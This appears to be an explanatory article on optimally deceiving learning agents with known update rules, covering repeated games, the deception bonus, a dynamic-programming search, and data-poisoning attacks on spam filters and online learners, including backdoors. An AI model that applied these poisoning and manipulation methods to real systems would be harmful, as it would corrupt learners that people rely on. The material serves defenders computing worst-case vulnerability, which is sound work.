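# Optimal deception of learning agents whose update rules are known

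## Deceiving a learner whose update rule is known

Many agents, both people and programs, decide what to do next based on what they have seen so far. Someone who knows an agent's rule for deciding can predict how each of their own moves will change the agent's behaviour, and can choose the moves that change it most to their advantage. Game theorists study this problem in repeated two-player games, and computer security researchers study it in attacks on programs that learn from data.

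*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates deception with the pool shark, a good player who plays badly until a stranger agrees to play for money, then plays well and wins. The stranger is the *learner*, because he chooses his behaviour based on what he has observed. The shark is the *deceiver*, whom game theory papers usually call the optimizer. The learner's *update rule* is the function that turns his past observations into his next belief, model or action. The stranger's rule might be as simple as "bet if she has missed more shots than she has made". The shark can deceive him without saying anything untrue, because he relies on shots she really played.

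### A guessing game

In a *repeated game*, two players play the same game for T rounds, and each collects a payoff in every round. T is called the horizon. The table below adapts an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, with the actions renamed. The deceiver hides a coin in one hand, and the learner either guesses the hand or sits the round out. Each cell lists the deceiver's payoff first.

| | Guess left | Guess right | Sit out |
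|---|---|---|---|
| **Hide left** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Hide right** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0.01 |

A *mixed strategy* is a set of probabilities for choosing among one's actions, such as tossing a fair coin to pick the hand. *Follow-the-leader* is the update rule of playing whatever would have done best against all past observations. Economists know it as fictitious play, and machine learning researchers as empirical risk minimization (ERM). In symbols, the learner's action in round t is

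$$b_t=\arg\max_b \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} u_L(a_s,b),$$

where a_s is the deceiver's action in round s and u_L is the learner's payoff. The rule is a reasonable one. If the other player really did draw every action from one fixed distribution, it would be optimal.

Suppose the learner breaks ties in favour of the leftmost column, so that with no history he guesses left. The deceiver hides the coin on the right and wins 1. The history now holds a single "right", so the learner guesses right, and the deceiver hides left and wins again. Both guesses now have a running total of zero and sitting out has 0.02, so the learner sits out, and the deceiver uses the idle round to hide right. This gives right the highest total, so the learner guesses right, and the deceiver hides left and wins. The last two rounds repeat until the game ends, giving the deceiver 6 points over ten rounds. No other sequence earns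 more, because every win after the first two needs a round beforehand to break the tie.

### The Stackelberg value and the deception bonus

How much of those 6 points comes from deception depends on what an honest player could have earned. Ahmadi and colleagues define non-deceptive play as playing a fixed mixed strategy that everyone knows. The *Stackelberg value*, V, is the most a player can earn per round by announcing such a strategy and letting the other side best-respond. V is zero in the guessing game, because the learner sits out if the deceiver announces even odds, and otherwise guesses the hand she favours and wins on average.

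The *deception bonus* is what the best sequence of actions earns on top of that:

$$\text{bonus}=\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_D(a_t,b_t)\;-\;T\cdot V,$$

where u_D is the deceiver's payoff (its expected value, if the learner randomizes) and each b_t follows from the deceiver's earlier actions through the update rule. In the guessing game the bonus is 6 over ten rounds and grows by about half a point per round after that.

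The benchmark is high, and some profitable lures barely exceed it. In a version of the pool hall with payoffs adapted from another of the paper's examples, the shark earns nothing from a round she plays badly. A round she plays well earns her 1 if the stranger has not bet and 10 if he has, and his own payoffs lead him to bet whenever her bad rounds outnumber her good ones. Playing well throughout earns her 1 a round. Alternating bad and good rounds earns her 10 every second round, an average of 5 a round, but requires her to plan ahead and give up money now for more later. She could earn almost as much, just under 5 a round, by announcing that slightly more than half of her rounds would be bad, because the stranger would then bet every time. Over a single round the bonus is negative, because a stranger who has seen no rounds and heard no announcement does not bet.

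The bonus is zero in games where one of the learner's actions is best for him whatever the deceiver does, because he always plays that action. Ahmadi and colleagues also construct a game in which the bonus can be arbitrarily large.

### Regret

A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that is best in hindsight. After ten rounds of the guessing game, the learner has −5.96 points. Sitting out every round would have earned it 0.10, so its regret is 6.06, and this regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero. Unlike follow-the-leader, multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule. It gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the action's past payoff.

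*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains why the Stackelberg value V is used as the benchmark against a learner. Under mild conditions, a player who faces a no-regret learner can secure about V per round by playing the Stackelberg strategy every time. The player doesn't need to announce the strategy, because the learner works out the best response on its own. The remaining question is whether a strategy that changes over time can earn noticeably more.

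A deceiver can sometimes earn much more than the Stackelberg value V per round. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that she gains nothing substantial beyond V if the two players' payoffs add up to a constant, or if the learner has only two actions. They then built a game in which the deceiver chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. She earns 2 whenever Bottom meets Right, but she loses 2 whenever the learner plays Middle, which is the learner's best reply to Bottom. So she plays Top for the first half of the game's T rounds, when Middle would have lost the learner a point every round. When she switches to Bottom, Middle has a deficit of T/2 points to make up. Left soon falls behind too, and the learner plays Right for most of the second half. The deceiver earns about T in total, although the game's Stackelberg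 value is zero.

Like the pool shark, the deceiver spends half the game making the one reply that would hurt her look bad to the learner. This works against any *mean-based* learner, meaning one that gives little probability to an action whose past payoff is well below another's. Multiplicative weights is one such rule. Ruling the plan out in every game requires a stronger guarantee, low swap regret.

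### What counts as deception

Ahmadi and colleagues call all this deception because the learner acts as if past behaviour predicts future behaviour, and the deceiver makes that false. *Towards a theory of deception* similarly defines deception as choosing actions to induce erroneous inferences and then taking advantage of them. Both uses are close to the psychological notion of fostering a false belief in someone else's mind. However, *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) points out that computer scientists have had to widen the definition to cover machines that cannot believe anything as such. For follow-the-leader, "belief" can be shorthand for the assumption that would make its choice the right one.

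People also use this tactic. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) had senders report on the true state to receivers over twenty periods, one of which carried more weight than the rest. Some senders were humans who profited from the receivers' mistakes, and others were machines that always told the truth. The results did not fit the standard equilibrium prediction. Human senders commonly told the truth until the most heavily weighted period, then lied in it.

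Researchers disagree more about whether randomizing counts as deception. Ahmadi and colleagues treat it as mere unpredictability: a player who announces even odds conceals her next move but misleads nobody about the odds. Much of the earlier work instead models deception as randomization, as with bluffing in Kuhn poker, a simplified two-person poker from 1951. A recent example is *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), in which a defender guards one of two assets and an attacker tries to infer which one matters. In the worked example, the defender sends resources to the decoy with probability 0.29. This leaves the attacker's belief at 53 to 47 per cent when he must choose, which makes him indifferent between his options. The paper calls this "purposeful deception". Yet the attacker, though poorly informed, holds the belief that correct Bayesian reasoning would give him.

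The disagreement is about whether deception requires the victim to make an error. The military theorists Bell and Whaley, whom *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* cites, would not require one, since their definition covers "hiding the true" as well as "showing the false". The narrower usage, which does require an error, seems more useful for judging how exposed a learner is. The Stackelberg value already includes whatever a player gains by openly randomizing, and she would gain it even against an opponent who made no mistakes. The deception bonus measures only what the learner loses through its update rule.

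Another line of research studies misreported payoffs. The learner in these models is a *leader*, who must commit to a strategy first and so tries to learn the preferences of the other player, the *follower*. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the follower behaves consistently as though he had someone else's preferences. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let him invent any preferences he likes, and they show how much he can gain with a two-by-two example. The leader earns 1 if both players choose their first actions, and nothing otherwise. The follower's first action earns him 1 when she plays her second action and nothing when she plays her first; his second action is a safe option that always earns him, say, 0.1. A leader who knows this plays her first action 90 per cent of the time, the most she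 can without making him switch to the safe option, and he ends up with 0.1. If he behaves as though the safe option earned him 0.9, she can play her first action only 10 per cent of the time without making him switch, and he ends up with 0.9.

That is deception by any definition that requires a false belief, because the leader is wrong about the follower's payoffs. Unlike the shark, though, the follower never drops the act, so his past behaviour continues to predict his future behaviour accurately.

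### Actions, observations and training data

The deceiver in these games controls only her own actions. In other settings she controls what the learner sees, and can mislead it by choosing which true observations to show it. She may also be able to add, alter or remove the data or rewards that the learner trains on so that it learns the wrong lesson, which is called *poisoning*.

An early real target was the e-mail spam filter. By 2004 most widely used filters included a component that learned from each user's own mail, usually by a simple application of Bayes' rule. For a word t, the filter estimates the probability that a message containing it is spam (S) and not legitimate (L) as

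$$P(S\mid t)=\frac{P(t\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(t\mid S)\,P(S)+P(t\mid L)\,P(L)}.$$

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, saw that a spammer can raise P(t|S) for any word t by putting it in spam. They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages and added to each spam message about a hundred words drawn at random from the thousand most common in English. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam. Its precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7 to 67.1 per cent. The precision of a second version, which discarded uninformative words first, fell from 94.5 to 84.5 per cent. Both versions still caught all the spam, but they also marked more legitimate mail as spam. For the first filter, the percentages imply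 roughly 235 such errors, up from fewer than 90.

This was a laboratory result, and Stern and colleagues doubted that it would carry over easily to practice. The big spammers would all have to cooperate, although each would do better by sending clean spam while the others poisoned the filters. Filters already trained on plenty of clean mail would change only slowly. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attacks and added one that flooded a filter with spam messages containing a single nonsense word each. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 real spam messages through. He concluded that poisoning is real, but either impractical or defeatable.

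In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) passed on a new study that cast doubt on this verdict. Its abstract reported that an adversary with access to 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Mason, a co-author of the 2004 report, noted the resemblance to the earlier attack and added that he had not seen spammers using it.

### Why a defender computes the worst case

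The spam episode shows that known attacks give a defender only a lower bound on how much the learner can lose. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound, since the attacker may simply have planned badly. Graham-Cumming concluded that researchers should find the working attacks, and the countermeasures, before spammers do. When the learner's update rule is known, researchers can do this thoroughly by computing the deceiver's best plan. If even that plan gains little, the learner is safe from every deceiver with the same powers and payoffs. Intuition is a poor substitute for this computation because the bonus can range from nothing to an arbitrarily large sum, depending on the payoff table.

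A deceiver who knows the update rule may still be unable to compute the best deception. With two actions and fifty rounds, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, about a million billion, and every extra round doubles the number. Computer scientists consider an algorithm fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Fifty squared, for example, is only 2,500, far smaller than 2⁵⁰. Some deception problems can be solved in polynomial time. Birmpas and colleagues proved that the follower can always find his best fake payoffs this way, and dynamic programming, which stores and reuses intermediate results, gives polynomial-time algorithms for some repeated games.

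Other deception problems are *NP-hard*, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Those include many scheduling, routing and logic problems that nobody knows how to solve fast. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them and prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding the best sequence against follow-the-leader is NP-hard, and that getting within any constant factor of the best payoff is also NP-hard.

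NP-hardness gives a defender little protection. It rules out a fast method that works for every game, including games with very many actions, but particular games can still be easy, and the guessing game above can be solved by hand in a few minutes. NP-hardness also hampers the defender at least as much as the deceiver, because the deceiver needs only one profitable sequence, while the defender needs to know that no sequence earns more than a certain amount.

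## Writing the deception problem down

In the guessing game, the deceiver can predict the learner's next guess from how many times she has hidden the coin on the left and how many times on the right. Each time she hides the coin, she adds one to one of these counts. She can therefore treat the learner as part of the environment and plan as if she were the only player.

Control engineers have a standard way of writing such problems. Let s_t be the learner's state at step t, the smallest summary of the past that fixes how it will respond from then on. Let u_t be the deceiver's input, which may be an action, a signal or a data point. The update rule becomes

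$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,u_t),$$

and the deceiver looks for the inputs that achieve

$$\max_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(s_t,u_t)+r_T(s_T),\qquad u_t\in U_t.$$

Here r_t is her reward at step t, r_T is her reward for the learner's final state, and U_t is the set of moves available to her. In the guessing game, s_t is the pair of counts, r_t is her payoff against the guess that those counts produce, and r_T is zero.

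Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, proposed this form, with costs in place of rewards, for attacks on learning programs of all kinds. He warned that writing the problems this way doesn't make them easy to solve, because f is usually complicated and highly nonlinear for real learners. The form also leaves out learners that plan against the deceiver, since a learner can respond only in the ways that f already contains.

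### Adding the learner's belief to the environment

A deceiver often has to manage her own position in the world as well as the learner's belief. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) included both in one reward, L(s, B, a), which depends on the environment's state s, the learner's belief B and the deceiver's action a. B can be any belief about the deceiver that matters to the learner, such as a guess at her destination.

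Their result concerns *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of planning under chance. Such a process has states, actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the environment works this way, and the learner's next belief depends only on its current belief, the environment's current state and the deceiver's action. Then the pairs (s, B) of environment state and belief are the states of another Markov decision process, and finding the best deception is an ordinary planning problem. If there are finitely many states and beliefs, well-known algorithms can solve it, and the best action depends only on the current pair and the time.

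Ornik and Topcu's main example is a robber on a grid with three banks, one of which is her real target. She gains 10 for each step she spends there while the cops suspect another bank, and loses 10 for each step she spends there while they suspect the right one. At each step the cops keep their current suspicion with probability 0.9. Otherwise they switch to a bank she just moved closer to or now occupies, choosing at random if there are several.

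A robber who walks straight to the target bank and stays there loses 10 at every step once the cops suspect that bank, so her long-run average approaches −10. Under the optimal policy, which averaged about 3.9 per step in simulation, she stays at the target until the cops suspect it, walks towards another bank until they suspect that one, and then returns.

In the second example, a watcher knows the target but must track the deceiver on a five-by-five grid. His belief is the square he thinks she occupies, so the joint process has 25 × 25 = 625 states. She earns up to 10 a step, depending on how close she is to the target, but nothing while his belief is within one square of her true position. Camouflage lowers her reward by 5 a step and hides her move nine times out of ten. If she never uses it, he always sees her and she earns nothing.

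The optimal policy is for her to reach the target under camouflage and stay there, earning a net reward of 5 per step, until he spots her. She then walks away in plain view, which carries no penalty, so that he updates his belief about where she is. That belief becomes false when she returns to the target under camouflage.

Both learners fall for the same trick indefinitely, and Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that these learners are easy to fool. The method can also handle a warier learner. For example, if the cops kept count of how often they had suspected each bank, an analyst could include those counts in B, though this would add states.

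### Goal, moves, budget and information

Apart from f, everything in the planning problem describes the deceiver, and the analyst has to decide what to assume about her.

When the analyst knows the deceiver's payoffs, the natural goal is their running total, which can be compared with the Stackelberg value. A target action is a better goal when the harm comes from one particular decision. Zhu's example is an attack on a *bandit* learner, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the reward each one brings. The attacker incurs a penalty of u_t² for changing the reward by u_t, and a further penalty λ whenever the learner picks anything but her target. The target need not be the learner's worst option, so the learner's regret can be a poor measure of the attacker's success.

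For a learner that is trained first and used later, only the final model matters. Zhu lets the attacker aim for one exact model, any model near it, or any model that classifies a chosen item the way she wants. A defender should usually assume the last goal. Reaching one exact model takes at least as much effort as reaching any model that makes the same mistake, so a defender who assumes the narrower goal can overestimate how hard an attack is.

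If the learner is already in use while it learns, the harm builds up over time, so Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) score the model at every step in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker may want to pull the model towards a target, push it away from a good model, or plant a *backdoor*, which makes it misbehave on special examples. A deceiver can also combine deception with another goal. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) uses a weight λ to set the balance. The deceiver commits fully to her main task when λ is zero and fully to deception when it is at the largest value allowed.

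The deceiver's permitted moves can range from her own actions to an entire training set. If the learner trains once on a fixed dataset, the problem has a single step, and the deceiver's only move is to choose that dataset. Zhang and colleagues' attacker alters each data point as it arrives, and other attackers falsify rewards. Giving the deceiver more moves can never make the worst case less harmful, so a defender who is unsure which moves to allow can start with a wide set and see which restrictions help.

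Some restrictions on a deceiver barely reduce what she gains. When Ornik and Topcu barred the robber from one of the two decoy banks, she used the other and earned about as much as before. Barring her from both cut her earnings sharply. *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (2026) gives a condition under which a deceiver's moves are nearly useless. A player with privileged information can use her own inputs to shift the point where a learning opponent settles, but if the opponent's payoff is flat at that point in the directions she can push, her deception has no first-order effect.

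The analyst can treat the budget as a cap on the total alterations or as a penalty for each one. People usually describe attackers in terms of a cap, such as access to 1 per cent of a spam filter's training mail. But a cap enlarges the state, because the best move then depends on how much of the budget is left. A penalty avoids this. Zhang and colleagues use one, as does *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), weighing the size of the changes against the learner's distance from the attacker's target.

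Varying the penalty for each altered message shows how harm grows with effort, but it can miss some budgets. Suppose altering one message gains the attacker 1 and altering two gains her 10. She will alter two if the penalty is below 5 and none if it is above 5, so a defender who varies only the penalty never learns what a single alteration can do. Another limitation, Zhu points out, is that the formula assumes effort adds up step by step. An alarm triggered by three odd messages in a row doesn't fit unless the analyst adds the length of the current run to the state.

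Finally, the analyst decides what the deceiver can observe. If the update rule is deterministic and the deceiver knows the learner's starting point, she can calculate the learner's state at every step and gains nothing by watching it. The cops switch at random, so a robber who can't see their suspicions has to plan with probabilities. In Ornik and Topcu's simulations, such a robber earned less than a fully informed one, but much more than one who took the direct route.

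Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the update rule, the current model and the data so far, but not the future data or the distribution they come from. She estimates the distribution, plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The extra cost of relying on an estimate is at most

$$\frac{\gamma C\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where C is the largest possible cost of one step, γ is the factor by which she discounts each later step, and ε is the total error in her estimated distribution. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 90Cε. Her total cost can't exceed 10C in any case, so the bound tells her nothing until ε is below one ninth.

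A defender who wants an upper limit on the damage can skip the estimation and assume that the attacker sees everything, including future data. This assumption can make a learner look vulnerable to attacks that no real adversary could plan. Uncertainty about the update rule is a separate problem.

### Finding the smallest state

A state is large enough if any two histories that lead to it, followed by the same further inputs, always produce the same responses from the learner. Otherwise, the state omits relevant information. The table shows this test applied to three learners, each facing a deceiver with two actions.

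| Learner | Smallest state in general | Possible states after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | How often the deceiver has played each action | 51 |
| Exponential running average | The current average | Up to 2⁵⁰ |
| Memory of the last 10 rounds | Those 10 actions, in order | 1,024 |

Follow-the-leader adds up past payoffs, so their order makes no difference. Storing the whole history would also give correct answers, but would require searching 2⁵⁰ histories when 51 pairs of counts are enough.

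An exponential running average gives recent rounds more weight:

$$m_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)m_t+\alpha x_t.$$

Suppose x_t is 1 when the pool shark plays badly and 0 when she plays well, and the stranger bets whenever m_t is above one half. The number m_t alone determines everything he will do, but it can take a great many values. If α is one half and m starts at zero, each round adds a binary digit to m, so every sequence of rounds produces a different number. In practice the analyst has to round m to a grid. Each rounding error is multiplied by 1 − α every round, so the total error never exceeds 1/α times the largest single rounding error. But when m is close to one half, even a tiny error can change whether he bets.

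Ahmadi and colleagues explain that a learner with limited memory chooses its action from the counts in its window, but also has to track which action is about to drop out.

Suppose the learner in the guessing game remembers only the last two rounds. If the deceiver hid the same way in both, the learner guesses that side again; otherwise it sits out. Starting from left, left, the deceiver's best plan is to hide right, right, left, left and repeat, which wins her a point every second round. Now suppose an analyst stores only how many of the two actions were left and how many were right. If there was one of each and she hides left, the new counts depend on the order of the earlier actions. They become two lefts if the older action was right; otherwise they stay at one each.

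An analyst who always assumes the first outcome will recommend alternating right and left and predict the same half point a round. But after the first win the window always holds one of each, so the learner sits out and the deceiver earns nothing more. Always assuming that the counts stay at one each is worse for a defender, because the deceiver then appears stuck and the learner appears safe when it is losing half a point a round.

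The state of Zhu's bandit learner consists of how often it has tried each option, the average reward from each, and its current choice. For a model trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each data point, the state must include every parameter. Zhang and colleagues also include the incoming data point, because the attacker sees it before deciding how to change it. No table can hold every such state, so they use numerical optimization and reinforcement learning instead. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) reports that here, too, attacks designed for data arriving in sequence did significantly better than an attack that ignored the sequence.

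### Deceiving an attacker who learns from data

Sometimes the deceiver can predict what the learner will end up with, without following its state at all. In one such case, Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, made the learner an attacker and the deceiver the defender of a machine. A list of numbers x describes the machine's condition, and it changes continuously according to

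$$\dot x=Ax+B_a a,$$

where a is the attacker's input. He wants a rule a = Kx that maximizes

$$\int_0^\infty \left(x^{\top}Qx-a^{\top}Ra\right)dt,$$

the disturbance he causes minus the cost of his effort. He doesn't know A, so he has to learn K from measurements.

While he is measuring, the defender adds an input Λx of her own. The machine now behaves as though A were A + B_uΛ, where B_u describes how her controls act on it, and he learns the best attack on this altered machine. She doesn't need to know his learning algorithm, because any algorithm that solves his problem correctly arrives at the same rule, K_u(Λ), which she can calculate in advance. She chooses Λ to minimize

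$$\|K_u(\Lambda)-\bar K\|_F^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^{\top}\Gamma\Lambda).$$

The first term measures how far his rule is from the rule K̄ she wants him to learn, and the second penalizes her input with weight Γ.

In the paper's example, x is a single number. Left alone, the machine follows ẋ = −x and settles down, but any attack with K above 1 makes x grow without limit. With Q = 1 and R = 0.5, effort is penalized so lightly that the attacker's best attack destabilizes the machine. Suppose the defender wants him to learn K = 0.2 instead and places no penalty on her own input. The equation for his best rule then gives Λ = −4.1. During his measurements, x shrinks so fast that a strong attack hardly seems worthwhile, so he learns a weak one. When she removes her input and he attacks, the machine follows ẋ = −0.8x and still settles down.

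Fotiadis and colleagues also simulated an aircraft with an attacker who controlled two of its actuators. Two published learning algorithms arrived at the attack the defender had predicted. The benefit of deception depended heavily on R, the penalty on the attacker's effort. At R = 0.2, the attack destabilized the aircraft without deception but not with it. Deception reduced the total squared disturbance by about 65 per cent at R = 0.4, but by only about 4 per cent at R = 0.6, because there the attack did little damage even without deception.

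The defender needs to know roughly what the attacker is trying to achieve. When the attacker's true Q and R differed from the values the defender had assumed, the same Λ still shrank every entry of his attack rule to at most about a quarter of its normal size.

The algorithm for choosing Λ amounts to gradient descent. Under certain conditions it is sure to reach a point where small changes bring no first-order improvement, but a very different Λ might still do better, so the result is only a lower bound on what a deceiver can achieve. The method also assumes that the attacker stops learning once he has his rule. If he kept measuring after the defender removed her input, he could learn the true machine and correct his attack.

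## Searching every sequence, and searching counts instead

The most direct way to find the best deception is to try every sequence of moves, work out how the learner would respond to each, and keep the one that has the highest payoff. With k actions and T rounds, there are k^T sequences. Three actions and 25 rounds give about 8.5 × 10¹¹ sequences, and a computer that tests a million per second would need almost ten days to try them all. Adding one more round would triple the time to about a month.

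Nearly all of this work is repetition, because follow-the-leader ignores the order of past actions. Ahmadi and colleagues call a learner *count-based* if its response is a function f of the counts (c₁, …, c_k), where c_i is the number of times the deceiver has played action i. The response can be a single action or a set of probabilities. Multiplicative weights therefore qualifies too, provided the speed at which its probabilities react stays fixed. In a game of T rounds, the number of different count vectors that can arise is

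$$\binom{T+k}{k},$$

which grows roughly like T^k when k is fixed. For three actions and 25 rounds it is 3,276.

### The recurrence

Let V[c₁, …, c_k] be the most the deceiver can have earned by the time she has played each action i exactly c_i times. V is zero before the game starts. Ahmadi and colleagues compute every other value from smaller ones:

$$V[c]=\max_{i:\,c_i\ge 1}\Big(V[c-e_i]+\bar u_D\big(a_i,f(c-e_i)\big)\Big).$$

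Here c − e_i is the count vector c with one fewer play of action i, and ū_D is the deceiver's expected payoff.

To see why this is correct, suppose her last action was a_i. Just before it, the counts were c − e_i, so the learner's response was f(c − e_i), whatever the order of the earlier actions. Her payoff in the last round therefore depends only on i. V[c − e_i] already gives the highest total payoff she can get by reordering the earlier rounds, so we only need to compare the possible last actions.

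The algorithm fills in the values for all the vectors whose entries add up to one, then those that add up to two, and so on up to T. The largest value in the final group is the payoff of the best deception. If the algorithm also records which last action gave the best value for each vector, it can recover the sequence by stepping backwards from that largest value.

The deceiver can choose her whole sequence of actions before the game begins. Randomizing doesn't help her, because the expected payoff of a random plan is an average over the sequences it might produce, and the best of those sequences gives at least that much. If the learner randomizes, observing its actions doesn't help her either, because its next set of probabilities depends on her past actions and not on its own.

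Ahmadi and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\!\left(k_A^2\,k_B\,T^{k_A}\right),$$

where k_A is the number of actions the deceiver has and k_B the number the learner has. There are at most about T^{k_A} values to fill in. Each requires up to k_A comparisons, and they allow k_A k_B steps to compute the learner's response for each one. A program that stores each response when it first computes it saves a factor of k_A, but k_A remains in the exponent.

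| Deceiver's actions | Sequences of 25 rounds | Count vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33,554,432 | 351 |
| 3 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 3,276 |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 142,506 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 183,579,396 |
| 20 | 3.4 × 10³² | 3.2 × 10¹² |

With three actions, the search remains manageable over many rounds: 50 rounds need 23,426 count vectors, and 1,000 rounds need about 168 million. But the table grows exponentially with the number of actions. The algorithm is therefore consistent with the result that finding the best sequence against follow-the-leader is NP-hard, since that result concerns games with many actions.

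Sometimes an even smaller state is enough. Deng and colleagues point out that a mean-based learner responds essentially to the differences between its own actions' running totals, and a follow-the-leader learner does so exactly. Suppose the deceiver has twenty actions and the learner has two, and the learner's payoffs are all −1, 0 or 1. The difference between the learner's two totals changes by at most 2 a round, so over 25 rounds a table indexed by the round and this difference needs fewer than 1,400 entries, while a table of counts needs about 3 trillion. The saving depends on the learner having few actions and small whole-number payoffs. With arbitrary decimal payoffs, nearly every count vector can produce different totals.

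### The guessing game worked by hand

The table below shows the deceiver's best plan in the guessing game over ten rounds. Each score is what the learner would have earned so far by always choosing that column's action, and ties go to the leftmost column.

| Round | Left, right so far | Score: guess left | Score: guess right | Score: sit out | Learner | Deceiver hides | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
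| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Guesses left | Right | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | Guesses right | Left | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Sits out | Right | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.03 | Guesses right | Left | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | Sits out | Right | 0 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.05 | Guesses right | Left | 1 |
| 7 | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | Sits out | Right | 0 |
| 8 | 3, 4 | −1 | 1 | 0.07 | Guesses right | Left | 1 |
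| 9 | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | Sits out | Right | 0 |
| 10 | 4, 5 | −1 | 1 | 0.09 | Guesses right | Left | 1 |

The dynamic program confirms that no other sequence earns more than these 6 points. Here is the part of its table that covers up to five hides on each side:

| Times left ↓, right → | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| **1** | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
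| **2** | −2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **3** | −3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **4** | −4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **5** | −5 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The cell for one left and one right holds 2, the larger of the two possible totals. If she hid left last, the history before that was a single right, worth 1. The learner was guessing right, so hiding left won her another point, for a total of 2. If she hid right last, the history before that was a single left, worth −1, and the point she then won brought her total to 0.

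The full table for ten rounds has 66 cells, compared with 1,024 sequences. Eleven of the cells describe a finished game. Of these, the cell with five hides on each side has the highest value, 6. The next highest value is 4, in the two cells with six hides on one side and four on the other.

Working backwards from the 6 shows that there is more than one best plan. The first two rounds have to be right, then left. After that, whenever the learner sits out, the deceiver can use either hand as the lure, as long as she hides the coin in the other hand next. She makes that choice four times, so there are 16 best sequences. A defender who looks for one fixed pattern could miss most of them. Counting her lefts and rights wouldn't expose her either, because an honest player at even odds would also average five of each. Only the order is different, and the learner ignores order.

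### How large the bonus can be

Ahmadi and colleagues make the bonus arbitrarily large by giving the deceiver in the guessing game a third action, a trap. If the learner is sitting out when the deceiver uses the trap, she gains B and the learner loses B. Otherwise, neither player gains or loses anything from it.

She hides right, then left, winning a point each time. The learner now sits out, and she springs the trap. Sitting out then scores so badly in hindsight that the learner guesses a hand in every later round, and she wins each one. Over T rounds she earns B + T − 1 points, or 1,009 when B = 1,000 and T = 10.

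An honest player can hardly use the trap, because the learner stops sitting out if she announces that she will spring it more than very rarely. In the paper, the payoff for sitting out is ε/T a round, where ε is small, and an honest player then earns less than ε over the whole game, however large B is.

"Arbitrarily large" here refers to the size of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff by 1,000, so that none exceeds 1, reduces the bonus to about 1 point over ten rounds, compared with 6 points in the original guessing game. When all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the bonus over T rounds cannot exceed 2T, so it can grow no faster than in proportion to T. The bonus in the original guessing game does grow in proportion to T, by about half a point a round.

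At the other extreme is a game with no bonus:

| | Learner's first action | Learner's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver's first action** | 0, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Deceiver's second action** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The learner's first action is always better for it, so the deceiver earns 1 a round, which is also the Stackelberg value. She could earn 10 in a round if the learner played its second action. Her total depends slightly on the rule for ties. If ties went to the right-hand column, the learner would play its second action in the opening round, when it has no history, and she would gain 9 more over the whole game.

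In larger games, a learner rarely has one action that is best whatever the other player does. If both players have n actions and the payoffs are independent random numbers, the probability that the learner has such an action is n^(1−n), which is 1/2 for two actions, 1/9 for three and about 1/600 for five.

*Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) studies a looser condition. An action is *dominated* if another action gives its player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A game is *dominance-solvable* if the players can discard dominated actions in turn until each has only one left. This condition doesn't protect the learner, even though such games look strategically simple. In Deng and colleagues' game, the deceiver profits by playing Top first and Bottom later. If all her payoffs from Top were slightly lower, Bottom would dominate Top and the learner's best reply to Bottom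 would be Middle, so the game would be dominance-solvable. Yet the same plan would still earn her almost T. Discarding Top assumes that nobody plays a dominated action, but the deceiver plays Top to lure the learner.

### A plan with no short pattern

In the guessing game, the deceiver soon settles into a two-round pattern, but short repeating patterns don't always come close to the best payoff. Ahmadi and colleagues built a game in which no short pattern earns anything, so an analyst can't always search only short patterns and ignore the horizon.

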